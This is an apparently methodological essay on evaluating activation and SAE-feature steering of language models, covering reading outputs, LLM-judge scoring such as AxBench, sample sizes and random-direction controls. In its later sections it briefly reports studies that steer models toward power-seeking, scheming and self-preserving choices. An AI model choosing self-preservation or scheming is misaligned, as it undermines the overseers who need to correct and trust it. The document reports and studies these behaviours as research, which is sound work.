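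At medium strength, the hair feature produces a coherent sentence that roughly matches its label. Arad and colleagues describe the "primary" feature's medium-strength text as showing no steering effect, which is fair if the target is the word "primary". But the high-strength text is about schools, so the teacher in the medium-strength text may be an early sign of the same effect. One sentence can't settle this, because unsteered models write about teachers too. One test would be to generate a few hundred continuations at medium strength and check whether teachers appear more often than in unsteered text.

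Arad and colleagues also give examples for three features with output scores of zero, whose logit-lens tokens were words for engineers, machines and exposure. The steered texts were about a pair of shoes, a friend who wanted to be an architect, and what American children eat. None has an obvious connection to its feature. But all three were generated at a strength of 0.2, the weakest of the 12 tried. Arad and colleagues picked each feature's best strength by dividing the number of listed tokens in the text by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. If a feature never produces its tokens, this ratio is zero at every strength, so it can't be used to choose between them. The examples therefore show that weak steering had no visible effect, but not what stronger steering would have done.

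The intended change is easier to recognise when it grows with the steering strength. Feldman and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with a feature for Marxism and asked it to react to an advertisement for a governor of Illinois. Without steering, the model praised the governor's record on education and healthcare. At a strength of 0.2, it praised a politician "fighting for the working class", and at 0.35 it called for support for the candidate's "fight against capitalism". Both steered replies were fluent and still about the advertisement, but the model invented the fight against capitalism. The advertisement mentions a higher minimum wage and nothing against capitalism. Whether this invented claim counts as the intended effect or a side effect depends on what the researchers wrote down beforehand.

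Collapse is obvious when the model writes nothing but "hair", but its early signs are subtler. Steering with Arad and colleagues' feature for activism produced a sentence about a movement for "human civil activism and peace movement", which "is an movement for peace movement". Their formula selected this steering strength as the feature's best. The sentence is on topic and contains a word from the feature's list, but a reader can see that its grammar is already failing.

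### Fluent answers that miss the target

Steering can put a concept into the text without changing the behaviour the researcher cares about. Durmus and colleagues tested a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" by asking the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, and the nurse was a woman in five of them and a man in one. At a steering strength of 5, it offered only one, in which "she answered politely". It then explained that "she" is a common convention because nursing has historically been female-dominated, and added that there are many male nurses.

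This answer is a success if the target behaviour is to discuss gender bias, but a failure if it is to stop assuming that nurses are women. On that second target it is perhaps a small step backwards, because the one "he" has gone. A single prompt is weak evidence of that, but the model's overall bias score on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, also rose as this feature was turned up. "Awareness" in the label seems to describe text that discusses bias rather than text that avoids it.

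At a strength of 12, the model greeted the user and wrote about how few men teach in elementary schools. It never mentioned the nurse or completed the sentence. The paragraph is readable apart from a garbled "in't we?" at the end, and someone who hadn't seen the prompt might think it was a reasonable answer to a different question. Readers therefore need to see the prompt, and a fluency score alone would not reflect most of what went wrong.

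### When the model returns to the question

A model can also begin an answer under the influence of steering and then return to the question. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In one case, they asked Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for human body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on. An LLM judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

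The steering appears to work at the start of this answer but to have little effect by the end, so reading only one part would be misleading. The most useful record describes both parts and notes where the change happened.

Restarts like this were uncommon. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. These figures exclude answers that drifted back gradually without an explicit restart. Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the one at which the average first attempt scored 30 out of 100. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetition, so a researcher who tests only one strength could easily miss restarts.

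Off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, so "Wait, I made a mistake!" does not show that a steered model has detected the tampering. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the openings of derailed answers and had it continue them as if they were its own. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Continued steering therefore seems to make recovery harder.

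They then asked why the answers stayed on topic after a restart. When they steered the model from the beginning of an answer, the text scored 8.7 for relevance. When they first inserted an on-topic passage from an unsteered answer, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement and that something else must explain the rest. This probably overstates the unexplained part, because episodes counted as resistance only if the correction had succeeded, which favoured the corrected texts over the inserted passages.

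### A written scale for failures

Notes from different readers are easier to compare if everyone uses the same descriptions of what can go wrong. Feldman and colleagues wrote a scale from 0 to 3 for an LLM judge, and people could use it just as well:

- 0: no human would have written this reply in this context. It loops, turns into gibberish, suddenly changes language or makes no sense as a response.
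- 1: the reply is readable but badly degraded. It may stutter, use words in unnatural ways or stray very far from the subject.
- 2: the reply works and fits the context, but is unremarkable or a little dry.
- 3: the reply is fluent and natural, and fits what it responds to.

Feldman and colleagues told the judge to compare each reply with its prompt and to ignore profanity, aggression, sentiment and tone. This keeps the judge from counting the target behaviour as damage. One of the features they steered was for insults, so a rude reply could be the intended result.

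Because the scale measures only damage, an intervention that does nothing scores 3. Readers need a separate column for the target behaviour, and probably another for the type of failure. A loop and a sudden switch to another language both score 0, but a researcher might lower the strength after one and choose another feature after the other. Some answers are also hard to score. The one about elementary teachers could get a 0 for making no sense as a response or a 1 for straying from the subject. A few worked examples next to the scale would help readers score such cases consistently.

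An average coherence score also depends on whether the least coherent texts are counted. Feldman and colleagues wanted readable texts for later experiments, so they removed the ones that the judge marked as invalid. Their average scores, between 2.25 and 2.59 for different models and layers, cover only the remaining texts. To judge the intervention, a reader would also need to know how many texts they removed, because a feature that makes the model produce incoherent text half the time could otherwise score about as well as one that never does.

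### Blinded reading by people

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, ran a small blinded comparison that would be easy to copy. They studied methods that make a model attend more to the instructions in its prompt, not steering with SAE features, but the design doesn't depend on the kind of steering. They drew 50 random prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as writing in capital letters. For each prompt they collected one answer without steering, one from an existing method called PASTA and one from their own method, DIRECTER. They shuffled the answers and removed the method names. Ten trained annotators rated each answer separately for whether it did the main task and for the quality of the writing, from 1 to 5.

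| Method | Did the main task | Text quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.0% | 4.36 |
| PASTA | 81.5% | 4.17 |
| DIRECTER | 85.9% | 4.36 |

The unsteered answers are essential because they failed at the main task 16% of the time. A reader who saw only steered answers would have blamed the steering for many failures that also happen without it. Shuffling the answers matters too, because Kang and Kim had a stake in how well their own method did.

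With 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so DIRECTER's lead over no steering is less than one prompt. The study is better evidence that DIRECTER did no obvious harm than that it improved the answers. Formatting requirements were a large part of what the method was meant to improve, but Kang and Kim measured those with software and the annotators were instructed to ignore them, so the annotators were checking for side effects. To test whether steering works, a study would also need to ask annotators about the target behaviour, such as whether the answer assumes that the nurse is a woman.

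Blinding helps most at moderate steering strengths, where the differences are subtle and a reader's expectations can bias the judgement most. It helps little when the steered text is obvious, such as a page of "hair hair hair". Outside readers also reduce this bias, because people who designed an intervention know what its output should look like and may recognise it even without a label. For *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the readers were five of the researchers themselves, who each compared 200 pairs of texts that their methods had steered towards different emotions. Their choices broadly agreed with those of an LLM judge, though by smaller margins.

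Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, recruited native English speakers online to rate generated texts. They screened participants for the ability to recognise emotions in text and kept the responses of 190 people, who gave more than 7,000 ratings of how emotional and how comprehensible the texts were. The texts covered six emotions and eight steering strengths, including zero. At a strength of about 0.15, steering reliably made most of the target emotions stronger while the text stayed comprehensible. These ratings are useful evidence because emotional tone depends partly on how readers perceive a text.

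### What reading finds and what it misses

Reading can reveal changes that no one planned to measure. Feldman and colleagues used the insults feature to steer Qwen2.5 7B as it played a council member replying to a resident who wanted to ban all leaf blowers. The unsteered reply strongly supported the ban. At a strength of 0.5, the reply mocked the resident's "failed attempts at relevance", as expected from the feature's label. At 0.2, the reply was polite but opposed the ban. Their activation-based measure of how strongly the concept was present barely changed, from −0.016 for the unsteered reply to −0.010 for this one, compared with 0.059 at the highest strength. This reply would probably have received full marks on the 0 to 3 scale, but a person reading it alongside the unsteered reply would notice that the model had switched from supporting the ban to opposing it.

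This could be chance, because the prompt left the model free to take either side and there is only one reply at each strength. But it suggests the hypothesis that weak steering with this feature makes the model more likely to disagree before it makes it rude. To test that, a researcher could generate new replies to many remarks and count how many disagree at each strength.

Reading the generated text can also help explain why a metric fails. McKenzie and colleagues built a second LLM judge to detect answers that drifted back to the question without an explicit restart. To check it, one person rated 40 answers without seeing the judge's scores. Answers that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 from the human reader. A closer look at the answers showed why they disagreed. Some answers had never gone off topic, so there was nothing to recover from. Others were entirely in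 a foreign language, or had mild traces of the steered concept throughout. McKenzie and colleagues decided not to use this judge for any quantitative claims.

Averages can also hide how the scores are distributed. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength so that first attempts would average 30 out of 100, but most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. Someone reading a dozen examples would notice that few were the mediocre answers an average of 30 suggests.

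But a dozen examples can't show how often something happens. If a certain kind of answer makes up a share $p$ of the model's output, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The value of $p$ for successful restarts in Llama 3.3 70B was 0.038, so a person reading 20 answers would have about a 54% chance of seeing at least one. Two careful people could each read 20 answers and disagree about whether the model ever recovers.

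Small shifts are just as hard to see. In Diallo and colleagues' study, after allowing for differences between raters, steering strength accounted for about 62% of the variation in disgust ratings but only about 4% in surprise ratings. The study detected the effect on surprise using thousands of ratings, but someone comparing a few pairs of texts would probably have missed it or put it down to chance.

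Even an honest researcher who reads the texts can also end up cherry-picking examples, because striking texts are more memorable than dull ones. Arad and colleagues' main experiments used 50 openings and 12 strengths, or 600 texts for each feature. If an unsteered model mentions hair in one text out of 200, about three texts in a set of that size would mention it by chance, and any of them would look convincing in a paper. Researchers can guard against this by publishing every text or by choosing which ones to print at random. If they print the most striking example, they can at least report how many texts they chose it from.

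## How are readings turned into scores, and how far can the scores be trusted?

AxBench needs 70,000 answers to test one steering method at one layer of a model: ten instructions for each of 500 concepts, each at 14 steering strengths. That is too many for a person to read closely, so researchers have an LLM judge read the answers and score each one. The scores depend on the judge's mistakes and on several of the researcher's choices, so they are less objective than they look.

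### The AxBench score

In the scale that Wu and colleagues designed for AxBench, the judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three properties. Yang and colleagues, who reuse the scale, define the levels like this:

| Rating | Concept ($C$) | Relevance to the instruction ($I$) | Fluency ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Unrelated | Not fluent |
| 1 | Partly expressed | Minimally or indirectly related | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing |
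| 2 | Clearly expressed | Clearly and directly related | At most minor issues |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. An answer rated 2 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. An answer rated 1, 1 and 2 scores 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. A fluent passage that is full of the concept but ignores the question is rated 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0. An ordinary average would give both the second and third answers 1.33, although only the second did any of what the user asked.

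The formula can produce only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. A low average therefore means that most answers scored 0. SAE features averaged 0.165 in AxBench. Every answer that didn't score 0 scored between 1 and 2, so between 8% and 17% of the answers must have scored above 0.

A score of 0 also doesn't show what went wrong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) labels responses as under-steered, successful or over-steered instead of scoring them. In one example, the model is steered to use emojis while answering "What is machine learning?" A plain definition with no emojis is under-steered, and a long string of emojis with no definition is over-steered. Both would score 0 on the AxBench scale, but a researcher should raise the steering strength after the first and lower it after the second.

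Reporting the three ratings alongside the overall score is therefore useful. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily for every method as steering strength increased. The concept rating kept rising when steering was applied at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text was becoming incoherent.

### Averaging too early

The harmonic mean penalises failures only if researchers compute it for each answer and then average the results. Suppose a steered model gives two answers. One is full of the concept but ignores the question (2, 0, 2), and the other answers the question but never mentions the concept (0, 2, 2). Both score 0, so the average is 0. If the researchers average the ratings first, they get 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Neither answer both used the concept and addressed the question, yet the method gets the same score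 as one whose answers were all partly successful, with ratings of 1, 1 and 2.

Averaging the ratings over all answers and then taking the harmonic mean gives a score at least as high as taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging, because the harmonic mean is concave. The size of the increase depends on how the failures are spread over the answers, so the order can also change which of two methods scores higher.

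This problem appears in *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which reports AxBench results for six models. Every overall score matches the harmonic mean of the averaged ratings to within rounding. For ordinary prompting on Gemma 2 2B, the average ratings are 0.74, 1.77 and 1.06, and the overall score is 1.05. Wu and colleagues had reported about 0.7 for prompting on the same model. The two tests may differ in other ways, so averaging the ratings first might explain only part of the gap, but the two scores still aren't directly comparable.

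### How well judges agree with people

A judge's ratings are only useful if they resemble those of a careful reader. In AxBench's human check, according to Yang and colleagues, five people each rated 30 texts, and their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with the judge's.

By this measure, the judge agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other, which was not very closely. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that rated every text half a point too high would correlate just as well. Averaging thousands of answers mostly cancels out random disagreements, so a judge like this can still compare methods across 500 concepts. It is much less reliable on the handful of answers someone generates to test one feature.

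Later papers report higher agreement, though on different tasks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, had one annotator label 102 steered texts as normal, related to the target concept or corrupted, using the judge's definitions. Three annotators checked 600 texts for *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, and Jafari and colleagues compared their judge with one person on 50 texts. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, checked 100 texts for four properties. They worked with diffusion language models, which refine all the words in a passage together instead of writing them in order.

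| Check | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Normal, on target or corrupted | 94% accuracy |
| *When is Your LLM Steerable?* | Under-steered, successful or over-steered | Cohen's kappa of 0.83 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Scores for steered texts | Intraclass correlation of 0.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sentiment | 99% |
| | Topic | 97% |
| | Formality | 89% |
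| | Fluency | 73% |

These numbers are not on one scale. Accuracy is the share of texts that get the same label, and some of that agreement is luck. If a judge and a person each call 80% of texts successful, they will agree on 68% of them even if both assign their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69. An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between texts rather than between raters, so a value of 0.70 does not mean the judge was right about 70% of the texts.

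The judge's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. In Gao and colleagues' check, the judge had labelled half of the texts as corrupted, and the annotator agreed with 98% of those labels, the highest rate for any label. For texts that the judge called normal, the annotator agreed with 84%. The figures for each label imply about 90% agreement across all the texts that the judge did not call corrupted. That is still good, and it is the more relevant figure for someone who works at moderate strengths, where few texts become corrupted.

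### Why fluency is harder to judge than sentiment

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that agreement depends heavily on the property. Their judge had to choose between sport and business, or between positive and negative sentiment. These options are clearly different, and the evidence for them appears throughout the text. Refusals should be fairly easy to judge for a similar reason. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used only the first four tokens of each answer to train their method to preserve refusals, because refusals typically start with phrases such as "I cannot".

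Fluency has no such markers. It is a matter of degree, and readers draw the line between "awkward" and "fluent" in different places. In Zhou and colleagues' check, two of the researchers saw the judge's labels and marked whether they agreed with each one. Their marks on fluency matched only 66% of the time, and would have matched 61% of the time if each had accepted a random 73% of the labels. So they hardly agreed about which fluency labels were wrong. The low figure for fluency may therefore reflect a vague standard more than a bad judge. The high figures for the other properties are probably slightly too high, because people who see a label first tend to accept it.

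Judges also don't always give the same text the same rating. For *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which used SAE features to make models less toxic, GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of the same 250 texts three times. Raw agreement between the runs was 87.6%. A judge whose ratings change this often can't agree perfectly with other raters, so repeating the ratings is an easy way to estimate how much agreement to expect.

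Checking a model judge against another model is a poor substitute for checking it against people. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, the labels came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, and agreed better with human labels than with those of the much stronger GPT-5.5, where kappa was 0.74. Checking only against GPT-5.5 would have underestimated how well the labels matched human judgement. With another pair of models, the same check could easily overestimate it, since both models may make the same mistakes.

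### What a judge can overlook

Mistakes by the judge do not always undermine a comparison. Let $p$ be the true share of answers that show the target behaviour, $s$ the share of those that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of the remaining answers that it counts by mistake. The judge then reports the rate

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for steered and unsteered answers, the reported difference between them is

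$$q_1 - q_0 = (s - f)(p_1 - p_0)$$

With $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.1, a true rise from 10% to 50% is measured as a rise from 18% to 50%. The judge's errors make the effect look smaller, but they wouldn't make an effect appear if the true rate hadn't changed.

Scores become misleading when steering changes the judge's error rates. Steered text often contains words related to the concept whether or not the behaviour has changed, and these words may mislead the judge. If the true rate stays at 10% but the extra words raise the false-positive rate $f$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the reported rate doubles from 18% to 36%.

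This risk is greatest when the judge is told which concept to check for. The AxBench judge needs the concept's name to rate its presence, but the name also narrows what it checks for. For example, when Anthropic's steered model answered a question about a nurse, it chose "she" and then discussed stereotypes. A judge given the concept "gender bias awareness" would probably rate that answer 2 for concept, but no part of the AxBench score measures whether the model still treated the nurse as a woman by default. Similarly, the steered model that invented a politician's "fight against capitalism" might well have earned full marks, because its text was fluent, on topic and about Marxist themes, and the scale doesn't rate truth.

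A judge's instructions can be narrow on purpose. *Breaking Bad Tokens* uses a fluency prompt with instructions to ignore relevance, informativeness and coherence with the wider context. This keeps one fault from lowering several ratings at once. But if a study reports only fluency, its scores won't reflect failures like the answer about elementary teachers.

A researcher can measure some of these errors directly:

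- Have the judge rate unsteered answers with the same instructions. Any concept it finds there is either a false alarm or something that the model writes anyway.
- Have it rate steered answers for a concept that nobody steered towards. High ratings suggest that it is too generous.
- Write criteria for the behaviour, such as "the answer does not assume the nurse's gender", rather than give only the feature's label.
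- Check the judge against people separately on steered and unsteered texts, since a single agreement figure can't reveal that the error rates differ.

Reading some of the scored texts also helps. Jørgensen and Hansen printed randomly chosen examples to check that the AxBench scores had no obvious flaws. They chose strengths at which the steering had a visible effect, so the printed examples aren't typical of all strengths. They also published every text their models generated, so anyone who doubts a score can read the texts behind it.

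### Multiple-choice answers and free text

Researchers can avoid the judge altogether by asking multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists two options, one of which shows the target behaviour, and the researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters:

$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

Measuring the model's preference between two researcher-written options at a single token is precise, takes little compute, and detects shifts too small to change any text. But the result covers only those options at that token, and free text may not change in the same way.

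A test question might ask whether the model would accept more computing power, with A for accepting and B for declining. If steering raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.45, the measured preference has more than doubled, but a model that always picks its most likely token would still answer B every time. In free text, the model might not mention power at all, because there are no answer options to bring it up. A long answer also gives it many chances to return to its usual behaviour. If option A always represents the behaviour being tested, steering that only makes the model favour the letter A will look like success, so researchers need to swap the order of the options.

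In 2024, Pres and colleagues argued that evaluations should use contexts similar to the tasks people will give the model, and should account for how likely the model is to produce the text being evaluated. When they tested two steering methods this way on behaviours such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), some interventions were less effective than earlier papers had reported.

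More recent work also favours open-ended answers. Li and Kasneci steered models towards power-seeking, corrigibility and claims of self-awareness, and had a judge rate the answers from 0 to 10. The original power-seeking vector raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 1.1 points. They kept multiple-choice questions as a sanity check, but chose free text because it "better reflects realistic model behavior than multiple-choice evaluation". This is a reason for their design, not a finding, but it is sensible if the target behaviour is something the model does while writing.

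Multiple-choice and free-text tests can also leave opposite impressions. With Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature, the model seemed more biased based on its multiple-choice scores but more thoughtful in its free text about the nurse.

Multiple-choice questions are still useful for narrowing down candidates and for testing behaviours that are choices between given options, but claims about what a model writes need evidence from text it generates.

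### Choosing the steering strength

The way researchers choose the steering strength can also make scores misleading. For each concept, AxBench tries 14 strengths on five of the ten instructions and keeps the one with the highest overall score. It then reports that strength's score on the other five.

An example shows why the split matters. Suppose that at every steering strength, each answer has a 10% chance of scoring 1.5 and otherwise scores 0, so the true average is 0.15. With five answers at each of 14 strengths, some strengths will score much higher than others by luck. If the 14 results are independent, the highest average will be about 0.54 in expectation. Reporting that number would overstate the effect more than threefold. On five new instructions, the chosen strength would be expected to average 0.15.

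Averaging over 500 concepts doesn't remove this bias, because the researcher picks the steering strength that happened to score best for each concept, so the errors all inflate the average. The comparison with other methods would also be unfair, because steering would get the best of 14 attempts, while prompting and fine-tuning, which have no steering strength to vary, would get only one.

In practice the exaggeration would usually be smaller than in this example, because answers to the same instruction at neighbouring strengths tend to succeed or fail together, and the weakest and strongest settings are rarely close to scoring best. It is hard to know how much smaller without making the split.

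Yang and colleagues did not split their prompts when they chose strengths for their tests of other languages and of smaller training sets. They picked the strength with the best average over all their English prompts and then used the same prompts as the reference, which they acknowledge "may introduce some optimism". The bias is probably slight. Selection inflates scores most when there are many options and few answers for each, but they chose one strength for each method rather than one for each concept, and they averaged over many answers. They also fixed the strength before looking at the other languages.

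Using separate instructions to choose the strength and to score it leaves only five answers for choosing among 14 strengths. That is too few to be reliable, so the chosen strength will often not be the best, and the reported score will then understate what the feature could do. The split also does not protect against systematic mistakes by the judge. If the judge is too generous to texts that repeat the concept's name, a strength that produces such texts will tend to be chosen on the first five instructions and then score well on the other five. People need to read some of the answers at the chosen strength to catch this.

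The same applies to every other choice researchers make by looking at scores, including the feature, the layer and the wording of the judge's instructions. They can't test a choice on the data they used to make it.

### How many answers are enough?

A small sample can easily miss a rare failure, just as 20 answers can miss a rare restart. With a failure rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

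$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Answers with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 answers, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same result. Twenty good answers in a row are therefore decent evidence that steering usually works, but they don't rule out a failure rate of one in eight prompts.

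The bound assumes that the answers are independent and that the judge detects every failure. Getting 20 answers from four prompts provides less information than getting them from 20 different prompts, because a prompt that causes one failure will often cause several. If the judge detects only 70% of failures, the bound for 20 answers rises from 14% to 20%.

Comparing two features takes even more data. Suppose one feature succeeds on 70% of 50 answers and another on 60% of a different 50. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the second feature could still be the better one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 answers for each feature. Using the same prompts for both usually narrows the margin, because it removes the variation from some prompts being harder than others.

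Checks of the judge also have margins of error. The 73% agreement on fluency came from 100 texts, so the true figure is plausibly between about 64% and 81%. In AxBench's human check, each person rated only 30 texts, so the difference between 0.57 and 0.58 is not meaningful.

AxBench bases each method's score at a given layer on 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 concepts. That is enough to compare methods with some precision, but five answers per concept are far too few to tell whether a particular feature works.

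## Would another direction have done the same?

Reliable scores can show that a model's answers became more polite after a researcher steered with a politeness feature, but not that the feature's meaning caused the change. Almost any strong steering disturbs a model's behaviour, so the researcher also has to steer in other directions and compare the results.

How much the output changes doesn't show whether the chosen direction had its intended effect. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), researchers steered the small model GPT-2 XL with an anger vector, made by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger", and with a random vector of similar size. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the output tokens more than the anger vector did.

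### Random directions

To make a random comparison direction, a researcher draws a vector $\mathbf{g}$ whose entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and rescales it to the length of the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{u} = \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert}$$

Adding $\alpha\mathbf{u}$ moves the activations as far as adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$. Because the activations have thousands of dimensions, $\mathbf{u}$ is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so it contains hardly any of the concept.

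A random vector should be rescaled to the length of the vector it is compared with, a step that is easy to overlook. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares vectors for individual languages with random ones on two benchmarks. On mathematics problems, the language vectors scored 65.87 and random vectors of matching length scored 62.43. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the language vectors scored 0.19 to 1.29 points higher, but the random vectors all had a length of 1. If the language vectors were longer, the random ones may have scored lower just because they changed the model's activations less.

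In a cleaner result from *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 2 9B with a vector for explaining things by analogy raised an overall score for its answers from about 3.22 to 3.94. Random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22 at every strength tested, so a general disturbance of the model is a poor explanation for the improvement.

Comparing against a single random direction can be misleading, though. *GEMS* (2026) tested whether vectors for points of view such as utilitarianism made related vocabulary more probable. They did so in about 77% of cases on average, compared with about half expected from a vector with no systematic effect. Random vectors averaged about 48%, but individual combinations of vector, scenario and vocabulary ranged from 10% to 76%, with 50 cases in each.

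Those extremes are too far from 50% to be luck in the choice of cases. A fair coin gives 38 or more heads in 50 tosses less than once in 6,000 attempts. A random direction can evidently have a consistent effect across many cases, even though nobody could have predicted which effect. A significance test against 50% would have approved some of the random vectors too, so the intended vector needs to stand out from a whole set of random ones. If it were just another random draw, its chance of beating all $k$ comparison directions would be

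$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

That is a coin toss with one comparison direction, and 5% with 19.

Random directions can also produce the target behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes attempts to switch models between Chinese and English. The language directions always worked better than random vectors of the same length, but some of the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family also drifted substantially towards English when pushed in random directions. These models may simply default to English when disturbed. Without the random vectors for comparison, a researcher would have credited the language direction with the entire switch. The paper recommends judging a direction against the model's background sensitivity to being pushed, rather than assuming that random directions have no effect.

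### Shuffled labels and unrelated features

Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Let $J$ again be the matrix that relates small changes in the activations to changes in the output scores, and let $D$ be the number of entries in an activation vector. Averaged over random directions, the squared size of the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} s_k^2$$

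where the $s_k$ are the singular values of $J$, which measure the model's sensitivity along different perpendicular directions. A random vector gets the average sensitivity. If later layers respond strongly to a few hundred directions and barely to the rest, most of a random push is wasted. A direction taken from real activations may then beat every random vector because it lies where the model is sensitive, whatever it means. The anger vector shows that the mismatch can also go the other way.

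For steering vectors made by subtracting averages, shuffling the labels gives a closer comparison than picking a random direction. The shuffled vector that Yang and colleagues used came from the same texts, layer and calculation as the real one. If each shuffled group contains $n$ texts whose activations have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the difference between the two group averages has a mean of zero and a covariance of about $2\Sigma/n$. The shuffled vector therefore tends to point along directions in which activations vary a lot from text to text, and later layers are more likely to use those than a random direction. If the real vector still does much better, the method of extraction can't be the whole explanation. The shuffled vector gets shorter as $n$ grows, so the researcher has to rescale it. Each shuffle also leaves in a little of the concept by chance, which is a reason to use several.

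The natural control for an SAE feature, which has no labels to shuffle, is another feature from the same SAE, chosen at random and added at the same length. This tests whether any direction the SAE has learned would have had the same effect.

Researchers can also compare against a feature that represents a rival explanation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the rival explanations were scheming, in which a model hides its aims, and sycophancy, in which it tries to please. Steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features made it treat its situation as a test more often, and steering with scheming features produced an increase of about the same size. Someone who had tried only the scheming features would probably have concluded that scheming was responsible. The similar effects don't establish that sycophancy is responsible either,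 because a general disturbance to the model could produce both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would also need to steer with features unrelated to either concept.

### Reversing the direction and varying the strength

Scores for positive and negative steering allow a more exact check for general damage than reading the answers does. If $B(\alpha)$ is the rate of the target behaviour at strength $\alpha$, the results at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ divide into a part that reverses and a part that doesn't:

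$$R = \frac{B(\alpha) - B(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{B(\alpha) + B(-\alpha)}{2} - B(0)$$

Adding and subtracting a vector do similar general damage, so the damage shows up mainly in $S$. The analogy vector did well on this test. Adding it raised the rating of the analogies from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the rating from 3.22 to 2.41. The drop alone would be weak evidence, since general damage would also make the analogies worse, but damage doesn't explain the rise.

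The test only works if the behaviour has room to move both ways. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B along a direction for awareness of being in a test. Steering towards awareness cut the model's rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering away from it left the rate nearly unchanged. If the two pushes were equally large and the second rate was exactly 56.7%, $R$ and $S$ are both 8.4 points in size, so the figures are consistent with either a general disturbance or a real effect. But a real effect might be one-sided here because there was little awareness to suppress. Words that suggest awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered outputs, compared with 5.2% when the model was steered towards awareness.

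If the target behaviour rises steadily with steering strength while the text remains intact, the effect is also hard to attribute to luck or damage. But neither a graded response nor a reversal shows that the direction's meaning matters, because a small push along a random direction changes the output scores by roughly $\alpha J\mathbf{u}$, which also grows with $\alpha$ and changes sign with it.

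### What a prompt can test

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. In AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, prompting averaged 0.894 on the 0 to 2 scale, fine-tuning came second, and ReFT-r1, the best steering method, averaged 0.543.

Prompting is the right comparison for someone who wants text about a concept and doesn't care how the model produces it. That person should start with a prompt. A prompt also checks the experiment. If it scores well, the model can produce the behaviour and the judge can recognise it, so an impossible task can't explain a low score for steering.

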